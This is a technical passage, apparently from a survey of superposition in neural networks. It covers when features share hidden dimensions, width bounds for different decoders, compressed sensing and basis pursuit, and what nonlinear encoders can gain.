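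Sparsity raises a feature's kurtosis. If a feature is nonzero with probability p and its nonzero values have mean zero, its kurtosis equals the kurtosis of those values divided by p. If the nonzero values are uniformly distributed over an interval centered on zero, the feature's kurtosis is 1.8/p, which is 36 at p = 0.05 and exceeds 3 when p is below 0.6.

The loss can be rewritten in terms of each feature's capacity Cᵢ, the fraction of a dimension it occupies. After choosing the best length for each direction, the benefit of giving feature i a little more capacity is

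2 [ (κ − 1)vᵢ / ((κ − 3)Cᵢ + 2) ]² per unit of capacity.

The threshold at 3 comes from the denominator:

- If κ is greater than 3, the benefit falls as Cᵢ grows. The first part of a dimension is worth more to a feature than the last, so it can pay to divide a dimension among several features.
- If κ is less than 3, the benefit rises as Cᵢ grows. Capacity is worth most to features that already have a lot of it, so the m most important features get a dimension each and the rest get nothing.
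- If κ is exactly 3, the benefit is constant. Equally important features can then divide the m dimensions in any way without changing the loss, much as they can in a linear autoencoder.

Above the threshold, the best allocation makes the benefit of adding capacity equal across all the features that share. As a result, a feature gets a whole dimension if its importance is at least some value θ, nothing if its importance is at most 2θ/(κ − 1), and a fraction of a dimension if its importance is in between. θ is chosen so that the capacities add up to m.

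For example, suppose six features with a kurtosis of 36 are compressed into three dimensions. If all six are equally important, each gets half a dimension. If the importance of one changes while the others stay at 1, the formulas from Scherlis and colleagues give that feature a whole dimension once its importance reaches about 2.3, and no dimension once it falls to about 0.09. At a kurtosis of 3, both cut-offs are 1, so the feature goes directly from no dimension to a whole one.

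The principle that shared features must have equal marginal benefits applies beyond this task, but the threshold of 3 doesn't. A 0/1 feature, shifted and scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1, has a kurtosis above 3 only if p is below about 0.21 or above about 0.79. But in the two-feature autoencoder, sharing lowers the error for every p up to 1/3, even without a bias. Kurtosis also differs from sparsity. A Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and heavy tails, has a kurtosis of 6, but its values are almost never exactly zero.

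### How much sharing can gain

Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner work out how much a whole layer can gain from sharing dimensions when the decoder raises each tied reading to an odd power q instead of applying a ReLU. The cubic decoder from the previous section is the case q = 3. They assume that feature values are symmetric around zero, all features are equally important, and there is no bias.

The recovered signal can be defined as the error of always outputting zero minus the network's error. It is only of order pm when features don't overlap or when the decoder is linear.

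With sharing, their theorem gives the following bounds when m is large enough and n is greater than m^q:

- The recovered signal of the best code is at most a constant times p·m^q.
- It is at least a constant times the smaller of p·m^q and m·p^(1/q).

The constants depend only on q and the distribution of active values. When p is at most 1/m^q, the two bounds have the same order, so sharing increases the recovered signal by a factor of order m^(q−1). With 100 dimensions and a cubic decoder, this factor is of order 10,000, but this result requires p to be at most one in a million.

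The upper bound has a short proof:

1. As with the cubic decoder, the output is a linear function of m^q numbers, which are the products of q entries of h.
2. The coefficients of this linear function are tied to W. Replacing them with the best possible coefficients can only increase the recovered signal.
3. The m^q numbers can be converted into at most m^q uncorrelated ones. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, each of these contributes at most the average squared size of the input along one direction, which is of order p. The total is therefore at most of order p·m^q.

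The lower bound comes from a code that stores m^q features. Raising readings to a power suppresses weak interference. With a cubic decoder, for example, an overlap of 0.1 leaks only 0.001 of the cubed value. Suppose every overlap is at most C/√m for some constant C. When one feature is active, the squared leakage into each of the others is at most proportional to C^(2q)/m^q, so the total over m^q features is at most a constant. The signal from the active feature is also a constant, and shortening the directions by a suitable factor makes the signal outweigh the leakage. Each of the m^q features then contributes an amount of order p.

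Random directions aren't good enough for this proof, because their largest overlaps are of order √(log m / m), and the extra logarithm makes the sum too large. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner therefore use finite fields to construct directions with smaller overlaps. The proof must also limit the error from inputs with several active features. When p is at most 1/m^q, the code has at most one active feature on average, so these inputs don't dominate the error. For larger p, the proof stores fewer features, about m·p^(1/q)/p, which gives the other part of the lower bound.

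Outside the very sparse regime, the upper and lower bounds no longer match. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner prove another upper bound, of order m, that holds for any decoder, not just powers, when the active values have a distribution similar to the normal (technically, a strongly log-concave one). No decoder has a lower squared error than the average of x given h, and under this condition the average changes smoothly enough with the m hidden numbers to limit its size. For m = 100, q = 3 and p = 0.001, ignoring constants, the lower bound is 10 and the upper bound is 100, while a code without sharing recovers 0.1. Sharing is clearly better, but how much better remains open. Numerical optimization with 10 and 15 dimensions agreed with the theorem at small p but didn't settle the question at larger p.

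The theorem also doesn't guarantee accurate readings. If active values are normally distributed, a cubic decoder recovers only 60% of a feature's variance even when the feature has its own dimension, because x³ approximates x poorly. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner also doubt that gradient descent would find anything like the code in the proof, because that code is so structured.

### Conditions for sharing

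These results imply that sharing a dimension lowers the error only when the features are sparse, similar enough in importance, and rarely active together, and the decoder has a nonlinearity that suits their values.

When features are dense, directions can overlap without making more features recoverable. Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved the two-feature ReLU model without a bias and described an example in a comment published with the paper by Elhage and colleagues. If both features are important and usually active, the best weights can both be about 0.71, so the network stores the sum of the features. For features that are always active, with values spread evenly between 0 and 1, this reduces the error from 1/3 to 1/12 compared with dropping one feature and guessing zero. Storing the sum has the lower error only because the model has no bias, since dropping a feature and guessing its mean also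 gives an error of 1/12. The sum explains just half of each feature's variance.

The required similarity in importance depends on how sparse the features are. In the 0/1 example, give one feature an importance of 1 and the other an importance of a, where a is at most 1. Sharing has a weighted error of p²(1 + a), while dropping the less important feature and guessing its mean costs a·p(1 − p). Sharing is therefore better if

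a > p/(1 − 2p).

For sharing to lower the error, the second feature must be more than half as important as the first at p = 0.25, but only more than one-eighteenth as important at p = 0.05. Elhage and colleagues make the same comparison for graded values and find that the best of these codes changes abruptly where their losses cross. In a larger autoencoder, with six features in three dimensions, Scherlis and colleagues found that a feature could remain in superposition even when it was orders of magnitude more important than the others. This didn't happen in their quadratic model.

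The choice of nonlinearity depends on the signs of the feature values. The two-feature ReLU code works only if values are never negative. If x₁ could be −1, then h = −1 could mean either that x₁ is −1 or that x₂ is 1. An odd power handles values of both signs, but it doesn't help in a single dimension, where overlaps have size 1 and 1^q is still 1. It needs several dimensions, where directions can have small overlaps that the power shrinks.

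Co-activation matters as well as sparsity, because two rare features may still tend to appear together. Let c be the probability that both 0/1 features are active. Storing them in opposite directions with the plain ReLU decoder gives an error of 2c. If the features are positively correlated, the best linear alternative is to store their sum, which gives an error of p − c. Opposite directions are better if c < p/3, that is, if one feature is active less than a third of the time when the other is. For independent features, this gives the same break-even point as before, p = 1/3. If the features are never active together, opposite directions give no error, even when neither is particularly rare.

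Features that often occur together can still usefully share dimensions through constructive interference. Prieto and colleagues trained autoencoders that did this by arranging features according to which ones tended to be active together, while the ReLU kept preventing false positives on inactive features.

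## How narrow the bottleneck can be for each kind of decoder

Sharing dimensions can lower the average error even when the decoder still fails badly on some inputs. Other theoretical results give a number of dimensions that is enough to meet a chosen standard of recovery. The encoder stays linear, h = Wx, and only the decoder changes.

Published results give different sufficient widths for k active features out of n, including orders k² log n, k log n and k log(n/k). They differ mostly because they use different standards of recovery. Some theorems cover every input with at most k active features, while others cover only most inputs. Some require exact values, some allow an error of up to ε on each feature, and some require only identifying which features are on.

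We compare the results using n = 10,000 features, with k = 10 of them active, and ε = 0.5. The error must stay below 0.5 for rounding to tell 0 from 1. Where a guarantee can fail by chance, we allow a failure rate of 1%.

### A linear decoder that works on every input

Garg and colleagues require one fixed matrix D to estimate every feature to within ε on every input with at most k nonzero features and all feature values between −1 and 1. As before, let M = DW. The entry Mᵢⱼ is the amount that feature j, at value 1, adds to the estimate of feature i. The diagonal entries should therefore be close to 1, and the off-diagonal entries, called leaks, should be close to 0.

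Their upper bound uses tied weights and directions of length 1. If every overlap is smaller than ε/k, then k active features leak less than ε in total. Random directions achieve this if the layer is wide enough. Suppose each entry of W is 1/√m or −1/√m, with random signs. The overlap between two directions is then an average of m random signs, and it exceeds ε/k in size with probability at most 2exp(−mε²/2k²). There are about n²/2 pairs, so all the overlaps are small enough with probability at least 1 − δ if

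m ≥ (2k²/ε²)(2 ln n + ln(1/δ)).

The width is of order k² log n, so for fixed k and ε the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. But the constants matter, because in the example the formula gives a width of about 18,400 dimensions, more than the 10,000 needed to give every feature its own.

Designed directions do much better. Each feature gets a different quadratic rule f(a) = c₀ + c₁a + c₂a², keeping only the remainder after division by 41. The hidden layer has 41² = 1,681 dimensions, split into 41 blocks of 41. In block a, the feature's direction has the entry 1/√41 at position f(a) and zeros elsewhere. Two different quadratics agree for at most two values of a, so no overlap exceeds 2/41, and ten active features leak at most 20/41, or 0.488. There are 41³ = 68,921 such rules, more than enough for 10,000 features.

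Garg and colleagues also prove a lower bound of order (k²/log k) log(n/k), which nearly matches their upper bound. The proof has four steps:

1. Alon proved in 2003 that an n × n matrix with 1s on the diagonal and all other entries smaller than μ has a rank of at least order log n / (μ² log(1/μ)). M has rank at most m, so a layer that is too narrow must have a leak larger than ε/k somewhere.
2. One such leak does not break the decoder. Garg and colleagues therefore apply Alon's result to every group of n/(4k + 1) features. If m is too small, each group contains a pair with a leak larger than ε/k.
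3. Turán's theorem, a result about graphs, turns this into a count. There are so many of these pairs that some feature's reading receives large leaks from at least 2k others.
4. At least k of those leaks have the same sign. Activating those k features pushes the reading of an inactive feature past ε.

The constant in this bound is unknown, and the theorem requires n to exceed 5k³/ε², which is 20,000 in the example. A cruder argument gives an actual number. Divide each row of M by its diagonal entry, which is more than 0.5. Active features can have either sign, so some input makes the k largest leaks in a row add up. After the division, those k leaks must therefore total less than 1 in size. The sum of all the squared leaks in a row is largest when they all equal 1/k, so it is below (n − 1)/k². The trace inequality used earlier for untied weights then gives

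m ≥ n / (1 + (n − 1)/k²).

This lower bound is just over 99 in the example, so the narrowest layer that passes the test has between 100 and 1,681 dimensions. When n is much larger than k², the bound is close to k², so the quadratic growth does not depend on the finer proof, which adds the dependence on n.

Neither lower bound assumes tied weights, and with untied weights, leaks can be small even when feature directions are far from perpendicular. Garg and colleagues start with nearly perpendicular unit vectors c₁, …, cₙ, a and b, and give feature i the direction cᵢ + λa and the probe cᵢ + λb. With λ = 3, any two feature directions have a cosine of about 0.9. Each direction is also almost perpendicular to its own probe, with a cosine of about 0.1. The readings are still accurate because the large shared parts, λa and λb, are nearly perpendicular. This construction needs long vectors and, in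 their proof, a layer 256 times as wide. If directions and probes have at most unit length, then as ε approaches 0, each probe must line up with its feature's direction, and the directions of different features must become perpendicular.

### Why a ReLU does not remove the square

In the worst case, ReLU can reduce the constant but not the near-quadratic growth in k, even though it made sharing worthwhile in the two-feature example.

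Garg and colleagues prove this for features that are either 0 or 1. Suppose the decoder adds a bias to each linear reading, then applies a function that never decreases, such as ReLU, and its output is positive exactly when the feature is on. Every reading with the feature on must then be higher than every reading with it off, so a threshold on the linear reading would also separate the two cases. They show that threshold decoding needs a width of order (k²/log k) log(n/k), the same as before.

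This limit arises because the function receives only one number per feature. Suppose the readings are scaled so that a feature active alone reads 1. The threshold must then be below 1. If k other features each add more than 1/k to this reading, their total exceeds 1, and no function of the reading can distinguish them from the feature itself. A standard SAE encoder has the same form, so the same worst-case limit applies.

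This is consistent with the two-feature example, where ReLU reduced average error. A worst-case guarantee also has to cover the rare inputs in which both features are active.

Ivanitskiy and colleagues give an exact test for whether one ReLU step with tied weights identifies the active features in every input that has at most k of them. When feature i is off, its highest possible reading is the sum of its k largest positive overlaps. When it is on, its lowest possible reading is |wᵢ|² minus the sum of the sizes of its k − 1 most negative overlaps. A suitable bias exists exactly when, for every feature, the highest "off" reading is below the lowest "on" reading. This condition is easy to check for any W, including a trained one.

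The best case they analyse is an equiangular tight frame, a tight frame of unit vectors in which all overlaps have the same size μ. In this case, an "off" reading can reach kμ and an "on" reading can fall to 1 − (k − 1)μ, so the test requires (2k − 1)μ < 1. They prove that this condition is exact when n > m + 1. Since μ is about 1/√m when n is much larger than m, the largest safe k is about √m/2. For random normal directions, they guarantee only a safe k of order √(m/log n).

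The frame result is consistent with the lower bound from Garg and colleagues, even though it has no factor of log n. An equiangular tight frame in m dimensions has at most m(m + 1)/2 directions, so if k is about √m/2, log n is at most about 4 log k for large m. The two logarithms in the lower bound then cancel up to a constant.

In the running example, the quadratic rules pass the test with fewer dimensions than the linear decoder needed. Using remainders after division by 23 and 21 blocks of 23 dimensions, 483 in total, gives 12,167 directions whose pairwise overlaps all lie between 0 and 2/21. The readout for an active feature is always at least 1, and ten active features raise the readout for an inactive one to at most 20/21, so a threshold between 20/21 and 1 always identifies the active features. The trace argument, adapted to thresholds, shows that at least 81 dimensions are necessary.

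### Most inputs need less width

In the worst case, k leaks of size about 1/√m all have the same sign and add up to k/√m. On a typical input the signs are mixed, and the total is closer to √k/√m. Keeping the total below a constant therefore takes a width m of order k² in the worst case, but only of order k on a typical input. A further factor of log n ensures that none of the n readings goes wrong.

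In one example, Ivanitskiy and colleagues encode 50 features in 25 dimensions using an equiangular tight frame whose overlaps are all ±1/7. Their test guarantees that one ReLU step works for up to three active features, but not for more. Yet they show an input with six active features where the readout is above 6/7 for every active feature and no inactive one.

Their theorem for random inputs assumes that each feature is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, independently of the others. The bias places the threshold halfway between a feature's average readings when it is on and when it is off. If W is a tight frame of unit vectors with largest overlap μ, one ReLU step finds exactly the active features with probability at least 1 − δ, provided that

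np ≤ m · [ 1/(8 ln(2n/δ)) − μ/6 ].

The expected number of active features can therefore be of order m/log n, as long as μ is much smaller than 1/log n. In the example, an average of ten active features would need about 1,160 dimensions without the μ term. They need about 1,920 with μ as small as the Welch bound allows, and a frame with μ that small may not exist at this size. The theorem can also guarantee that every output is within a chosen error of the true 0 or 1, but the required width grows with the inverse square of that error.

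Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, fixes the active features and makes the directions random instead. Each direction is a uniformly random unit vector, and the active values are at most 1 in size and independent of the directions. The decoder is linear and tied, with no ReLU. The leak into any one reading is a sum of at most k terms, and it reaches ε with probability at most 2exp(−mε²/2k). Adding this up over all n features gives the sufficient width

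m ≥ (2k/ε²) ln(2n/δ).

For k = 10, n = 10,000, ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.01, the width is 80 × 14.51, or about 1,160 dimensions. Noise in the hidden vector raises the requirement. For example, reserving half of the permitted error for noise quadruples the width.

The bound is somewhat conservative. Vompa ran 40,000 trials at each of many settings, with up to 4,096 features and 512 dimensions, and found that a normal approximation to the leaks predicted the failure rate well when failures were rare. In the example, that approximation gives a width of about 960.

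The guarantee applies to any one set of ten features chosen without looking at the directions, but not to all sets at once. There are about 2.7 × 10³³ sets of ten features, so a code that fails on a tiny share of them still fails on many. Covering every set and every combination of signs requires summing the failure probabilities over all of them, which adds roughly k ln(n/k) + 1.7k to the logarithm in Vompa's formula. With random directions, this added term is the source of the second factor of k, and it brings the width back to order k² log(n/k), or about 7,900 dimensions in the example.

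Whether that is worthwhile depends on which combinations of features occur. Vompa gives the example of "Christmas in July", where a decoder cannot rely on which features usually appear together. If such combinations are rare and mistakes on them do little harm, the bound linear in k is more relevant. But both theorems for typical inputs assume some form of independence, between the features themselves or between the active features and the directions. Training can break this assumption by adapting the directions to the data, which could make interference on common inputs weaker or stronger than the formulas predict.

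### Searching for a sparse explanation

All the decoders so far calculate each feature's reading separately. Basis pursuit, the compressed-sensing method described earlier, estimates all the features together. Among the vectors x′ that satisfy Wx′ = h, it picks the one whose entries have the smallest total absolute value. Finding the vector with the fewest nonzero entries would mean searching through combinations of features, whereas minimizing the total absolute value is a linear program that can be solved efficiently.

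The three colour directions, 120 degrees apart, sum to zero, so adding the same amount t to all three colours leaves h unchanged. For pure red, the candidates are (1 + t, t, t), with total absolute value |1 + t| + 2|t|. This is smallest at t = 0, so basis pursuit recovers red exactly. For red at 1 and green at 0.5, basis pursuit fails because the total is smallest at t = −0.5, which gives (0.5, 0, −0.5). Forbidding negative amounts rules out that answer, and basis pursuit then recovers the right one. Constraints on the possible values can therefore matter as much as the search method.

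*Near Optimal Signal Recovery From Random Projections* (Candes and Tao, 2004) showed that a linear program of this kind can recover sparse vectors from a small number of random measurements, which here are the hidden dimensions. It can also approximately recover vectors whose entries shrink quickly without being exactly zero. Later work showed that, for random normal directions, a width of order k log(n/k) is enough to recover every vector with at most k nonzero entries exactly, so the required width grows roughly linearly in k.

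The constants in early proofs were enormous. According to Rudelson and Vershynin, in *Sparse reconstruction by convex relaxation*, they were of order 2,000 or more, which in the example would mean over 100,000 dimensions for 10,000 features. Rudelson and Vershynin reduced the threshold to about

11.7k (1.5 + ln(n/k)),

apart from a correction that vanishes for large problems. This gives about 980 dimensions in the example. Their guarantee is weak right at the threshold, however, and their probability formula requires about 1,730 dimensions for a 99% chance that a random code works on every input.

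Recovering one given input takes far fewer dimensions. *Simple Bounds for Recovering Low-complexity Models* (2011) cites 2k ln(n/k) + 5k/4 as the best explicit bound known at the time, which is about 151 dimensions here. This is also a threshold, and by the formula in *The Convex Geometry of Linear Inverse Problems* (2010), the probability of success is at least roughly 1 − exp(−(√m − √151)²/2), which reaches 99% at about 235 dimensions. Vompa's linear decoder needs about 1,160 for the same kind of guarantee, and it recovers the values only to within 0.5. Basis pursuit can also handle noise if Wx′ only has to be close enough to h. At about 940 dimensions, the same theory shows that the error vector is at most four times as long as the largest possible noise vector, with 99% probability.

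The table compares these widths with the widths for a larger problem, in which 100 of 1,000,000 features are active. Each range gives lower and upper bounds on the smallest possible width, and each single figure is a width that is sufficient according to the theorems.

| Decoder | Inputs covered | What it recovers | Width, 10 of 10,000 active | Width, 100 of 1,000,000 active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
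| Linear | Every input | Values to within 0.5 | 100 to 1,681 | about 9,900 to 160,801 |
| One threshold step | Every 0/1 input | Which features are on | 81 to 483 | about 9,700 to 42,411 |
| One ReLU step, smallest possible overlaps | 99% of random 0/1 inputs | Which features are on | about 1,920 | about 18,750 |
| Linear, random directions | One given set, with 99% probability | Values to within 0.5 | about 1,160 | about 15,300 |
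| Basis pursuit, random directions | Every input, with 99% probability | Exact values | about 1,730 | about 14,900 |
| Basis pursuit, random directions | One given input, with 99% probability | Exact values | about 235 | about 2,250 |

With ten active features, k and k² differ too little to determine how the codes rank by width. The designed threshold code covers every input with fewer dimensions than the random linear code needs for one given set. From 10 to 100 active features, the widths of the designed codes grow about 90-fold, while those of the others grow only about 9- to 13-fold. Even at 100, these figures do not prove that every linear decoder needs more width than basis pursuit, because the lower bound for linear decoders is 9,900 and the figure for basis pursuit is 14,900. The theorem that separates the two is about growth, and its constants are too loose to show which needs more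 width at this size.

Basis pursuit also needs more from the encoder than small pairwise overlaps. The usual sufficient condition, restricted isometry, requires W to nearly preserve the length of every sufficiently sparse vector. Shi and colleagues note that when n is much larger than m, proofs based only on pairwise overlaps cover at most about √m active features, while proofs based on restricted isometry can cover many more. But restricted isometry is hard to check for a particular matrix, and Rudelson and Vershynin knew of random constructions that satisfied it at these widths but no explicit ones. A trained encoder may or may not satisfy it.

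The search also has to run again for every input. A network layer that applies one linear map and one ReLU cannot solve a linear program, so the near-quadratic bound applies if the next layer must detect any combination of features in a single step. Several layers could do better. Vompa cites a proof that transformers can perform iterative sparse recovery, but the proof doesn't establish whether language models do so.

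### What no decoder can recover

Some information is lost before any decoder can act, as with the dark red and the salmon that share a hidden vector. In that three-colour code, when only one feature is active, a decoder can recover it exactly, whatever its strength. But when all three are equally active, as in white, their directions cancel and h is (0, 0), the same as for black, where none is active. Any decoder must give white and black the same estimate, so it is wrong for at least one of them, and the error can be arbitrarily large if the features can be arbitrarily strong.

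The collision happens because the three directions sum to zero. Spreading them further apart would not help, because the triangle already meets the Welch bound. Allowing at most two colours at a time prevents the collision, since two such mixtures can never differ by an equal amount of all three.

A similar argument limits every decoder when feature values can have either sign. If m is less than 2k, any 2k feature directions are linearly dependent, so some nontrivial combination of them sums to zero. Moving half of its terms to the other side gives two different inputs that share a hidden vector, each with at most k active features. Exact recovery of every input therefore requires at least 2k dimensions, or 20 in the example.

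That limit does not apply to features that are only 0 or 1. If the weights of 1 and 2 from the two-feature example continue as 4, 8 and so on, a single hidden number can record the whole input in binary. But the last of 10,000 features would have a weight of 2⁹⁹⁹⁹, which no real network could store with the necessary precision. By the counting limit that Shi and colleagues give, m coordinates with L distinguishable levels each can separate at most Lᵐ inputs. Specifying which ten of 10,000 features are active takes about 111 bits, so with 256 levels per coordinate, the bottleneck needs at least 14 dimensions. This limit holds for any decoder and any compressing encoder, linear or not.

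## What a nonlinear compressing encoder can gain in theory

A nonlinear encoder can map each input to any point in the hidden space, while a linear encoder can only produce weighted sums of fixed directions. Whether this freedom lowers the error depends on how precisely the hidden layer stores its numbers, how the decoder uses them and how sparse the features are.

### Why precision has to enter

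With perfect precision, the linear code h = x₁ + 2x₂ + 4x₃ + … + 2ⁿ⁻¹xₙ stores any number of 0/1 features in one dimension, so a nonlinear encoder offers no further gain.

Simple decoders can't recover every feature from this code. The last feature is on when h is at least 2ⁿ⁻¹, so a single threshold recovers it. But the first feature is on when h is odd, so with ten features the correct output switches 1,023 times as h runs from 0 to 1,023. A ReLU network with one hidden layer would need about a thousand neurons to reproduce that output. If the features are independent with equal variances, a linear decoder explains about 3/4 of the last feature's variance, 3/16 of the next one's, and so on. These shares add up to 1, the number of dimensions.

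The code also fails under noise. With ten features, an error of 0.1% of the range of h is enough to flip the first feature, and each added feature halves the error that the code can tolerate. If each hidden number has an average square of 1 and receives normally distributed noise of variance σ², it can carry at most

½ log₂(1 + 1/σ²) bits,

by a formula of Claude Shannon's. At σ = 0.1 that is 3.3 bits. The 111 bits that specify ten active features out of 10,000 therefore need about 33 dimensions. At σ = 1 they need about 220. Like the count of distinguishable levels, this bound applies to every encoder and every decoder.

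For features with graded values, the encoder's continuity also matters. Krieg, Novak and Ullrich (2024), in *How many continuous measurements are needed to learn a vector?*, point out that a discontinuous encoder can store any vector in a single number, because a line has as many points as a space of any dimension. But by the Borsuk–Ulam theorem, a continuous map from n numbers to fewer than n sends some pair of inputs to the same hidden vector, and those inputs can be arbitrarily far apart. In the worst case, a fixed continuous encoder therefore needs as many dimensions for dense vectors as a linear one. The survey *Approximation of Functions* (2026) makes the same comparison.

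The same theorem limits the gain for sparse inputs. If feature values can have either sign, the inputs that use only one fixed set of k features fill a k-dimensional space, so a continuous encoder needs at least k dimensions to keep them distinct. Almost any linear encoder with 2k dimensions separates all inputs with at most k active features, because any 2k of its feature directions are linearly independent. With perfect precision and an unlimited decoder, continuous nonlinear encoding therefore saves at most half the dimensions.

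However, failures can be very rare. Krieg and colleagues describe a continuous encoder with a single output that recovers any given input to within ε with probability 1 − δ. It fills the space with small cubes separated by thin gaps, shifts the grid at random, gives each cube its own value of h, and interpolates in the gaps. Only inputs in the gaps cause errors. But h must take as many distinct values as there are cubes, so this code also requires extreme precision. Krieg and colleagues consider arbitrary continuous measurements too general to be realistic.

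### The best nonlinear encoder has the same threshold as a random linear one

*Optimal Phase Transitions in Compressed Sensing* (Wu and Verdú, 2012) compares how small m/n can be before recovery fails for the best nonlinear encoder, the best linear encoder, and a linear encoder with random normal weights. Each encoder is paired with the best possible decoder.

Their answer uses the information dimension of a feature, which measures how fast its description grows with precision. Round the feature's value x down to a multiple of 1/M, and let H be the entropy of the result, that is, the average number of bits needed to record it. The information dimension is the limit of H / log₂ M as M grows. Some cases show what it counts:

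- A value spread evenly between 0 and 1 takes log₂ M bits, so its information dimension is 1.
- A 0/1 feature never takes more than one bit, so its information dimension is 0.
- A feature that is zero with probability 1 − p and otherwise has a continuous distribution has an information dimension of p. Recording whether it is active takes a fixed number of bits, and only active values need further digits.

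For the last kind with p = 0.05 and active values spread evenly between 0 and 1, recording whether the feature is active takes 0.29 bits on average. Each binary digit of precision in the active value adds an average of 0.05 bits, so ten digits bring the total to about 0.79 bits and twenty to about 1.29.

Wu and Verdú prove that the threshold for m/n is p for all three encoders. Above it, the probability of exact recovery approaches 1 as n grows. A random linear encoder therefore needs only slightly more dimensions than there are active features, and no nonlinear encoder with a comparably stable decoder can manage with fewer.

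The number of hidden dimensions needed is smaller than the 2k of the worst-case argument because the decoder no longer has to resolve rare ambiguities. Suppose two features are active and there are three hidden dimensions. Each pair of features spans a plane, and any two of these planes cross in a line. If h is on that line, a decoder can't determine which pair is active. But if the active values have a continuous distribution, h lands on such a line with probability zero.

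The theorem assumes that:

- n goes to infinity while m/n stays fixed;
- the features are independent and share one distribution, which the decoder knows;
- that distribution mixes discrete values, such as zero, with a continuous part;
- the decoder can be any function that satisfies a continuity condition, however long it would take to compute.

The last assumption matters most for neural networks. With ten of 10,000 features active on average, p is 0.001 and the threshold is about 10 dimensions. With the same random encoder but basis pursuit as the decoder, the threshold is about 2p ln(1/p) per feature for small p, or 138 dimensions here. The decoder can therefore change the threshold 14-fold, even though replacing the random encoder with the best nonlinear one does not change it.

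Operating near the threshold also makes a decoder more sensitive to errors in h. Wu and Verdú bound how much their decoder can magnify such an error. For p = 0.05, their formula gives an upper limit of about 1,100 at twice the threshold and about 4 × 10¹⁰ at 1.2 times the threshold. These limits come from a proof, and the true factors may be far smaller. Wu and Verdú leave open whether the true factor has to grow so fast.

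### Dense features and low noise

A second version of the theorem adds noise of variance σ² to each hidden number, with the hidden numbers scaled to an average square of 1. The threshold is now the smallest m/n at which the squared error stays within a constant multiple of σ², and it is again p for all three encoders. But encoders with the same threshold can still have very different errors below and above it.

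Dense features show the largest difference. If all n features are independent and normally distributed with variance 1, the threshold is m = n. With half as many dimensions as features, Wu and Verdú's formulas give these errors per feature:

| Noise variance σ² | Best linear encoder | Best nonlinear encoder |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 0.0001 | 0.50 | 0.01 |

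The linear encoder loses half of the variance even when the hidden layer has very little noise. The nonlinear encoder becomes more accurate as the noise falls, because a hidden number with little noise can carry several less precise numbers. At a noise variance of 1, it gains almost nothing from this. The nonlinear figures are limits for an encoder that compresses long inputs jointly, so a code for a few features at a time will do somewhat worse.

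For sparse features, a linear encoder is already accurate above the threshold, and nonlinear encoding needs much lower noise to improve on it. As σ² falls, the linear error shrinks in proportion to σ², and the best nonlinear error in proportion to σ² raised to the power (m/n)/p. At twice the threshold, that power is 2. For example, with p = 0.05, normally distributed active values, m = 0.1n and σ² = 10⁻⁵, the error per feature is about 10⁻⁵ for a random linear encoder and 3 × 10⁻⁷ for the best nonlinear one. The linear figure comes from a statistical physics method that Wu and Verdú did not prove valid. The two formulas give the same error when σ² is about 1/2,800, where the noise is about 2% of the size of the hidden values. At higher noise, the formulas no longer describe the errors well, so they are not evidence of a large gain there.

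### Two dense values in one dimension

An appendix by Elhage and colleagues gives a nonlinear code simple enough to check by hand. Two features x and y are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the hidden layer has one dimension. The encoder rounds x down to one of Z levels and squeezes y inside the level:

h = (⌊Zx⌋ + y) / Z,

where ⌊Zx⌋ is Zx rounded down to a whole number. With Z = 3, the inputs x = 0.5 and y = 0.2 give h = (1 + 0.2)/3 = 0.4. To decode, multiply h by 3 to get 1.2. The whole part means that x lies between 1/3 and 2/3, so the best guess is 0.5, and the fractional part is y.

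This decoder recovers y exactly, and its error on x is the variance within one level, 1/(12Z²). For Z = 3, the total error is 0.0093. The best linear code has an error of 1/12, or 0.083, whether it keeps one feature and replaces the other with its mean or stores their average. The nonlinear code's error is nine times smaller, even though neither feature is sparse.

A network of ReLU neurons can't compute the jumps exactly, so Elhage and colleagues replaced them with steep but continuous segments. On such a segment, h passes through values that represent other inputs, so the decoder reconstructs the wrong input. Even with segments 0.1 wide and Z = 3, the code had a lower error than linear compression.

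Noise in h does more damage because it becomes Z times larger in y, and near the edge of a level it can push h into the next one, so that a y close to 1 is decoded as close to 0. With Z = 3 and normal noise of standard deviation 0.01, the total error rises from 0.0093 to about 0.027, mostly because of these jumps. With a standard deviation of 0.1, the total error is about 0.15, worse than keeping one feature.

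A better arrangement avoids most of the jumps. If y runs upwards in the first level, downwards in the second and upwards again in the third, crossing an edge barely changes y and moves x by only one level. At the lower noise, this gives an error of about 0.012. *On Zero Delay Source-Channel Coding* (2013) applies the same principle to two normally distributed values sent through one noisy number. Its encoder maps each pair of values to a position along a spiral-like curve in the plane, so a small error in h moves the estimate only a short way along the curve. Numerical optimisation improved on a standard Archimedean spiral at every noise level tested, although the search started from such a spiral and did not find the shape from scratch.

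Elhage and colleagues also doubted such codes because they need many neurons. They counted two ReLU neurons for each line segment and 12 for each level, so a code with Z = 3 needs about 36 neurons for compression and decompression together, and saves one dimension. Using that many neurons might be worthwhile if a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, kept the compressed value in its residual stream (the vector that its layers pass along and add to) for many layers before decompressing it. They also noted that one hidden dimension and dense features are close to the worst conditions for superposition, which does much better with sparse features and many dimensions. They expected superposition to do better than such codes in large models but said that this was only intuition.

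### Helping a decoder that is too simple

When a decoder can't search for a sparse explanation, a nonlinear encoder can partly compensate by choosing a code that the decoder will reconstruct more accurately. With the three colour directions, for example, red at 1 and green at 0.5 have the linear code (0.75, 0.43), which the plain ReLU decoder reconstructs as 0.75, 0 and 0. If the encoder instead outputs (1, 1.15), the inner products with the three directions are 1, 0.5 and −1.5, and ReLU recovers the original values of 1, 0.5 and 0.

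This works for every mixture of at most two colours. The encoder picks the point whose readings for the two active colours are correct, and the third reading is then negative because the three directions sum to zero. The decoder is unchanged, and noise in h still changes its readings only in proportion. The difficulty is now in the encoder. Red at 1 with a trace of green must go to about (1, 0.58), and red at 1 with a trace of blue to about (1, −0.58), so the encoder's output has to jump between two nearly identical inputs. If the encoder smooths the jump, it makes errors on faint second colours.

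For 0/1 features, the same freedom removes the near-quadratic growth in width that Garg and colleagues proved for threshold decoders with linear encoders. Number the features 1 to n. For an input whose active features form a set S of size k, define

q(t) = ½ − the product of (t − i)² over all i in S.

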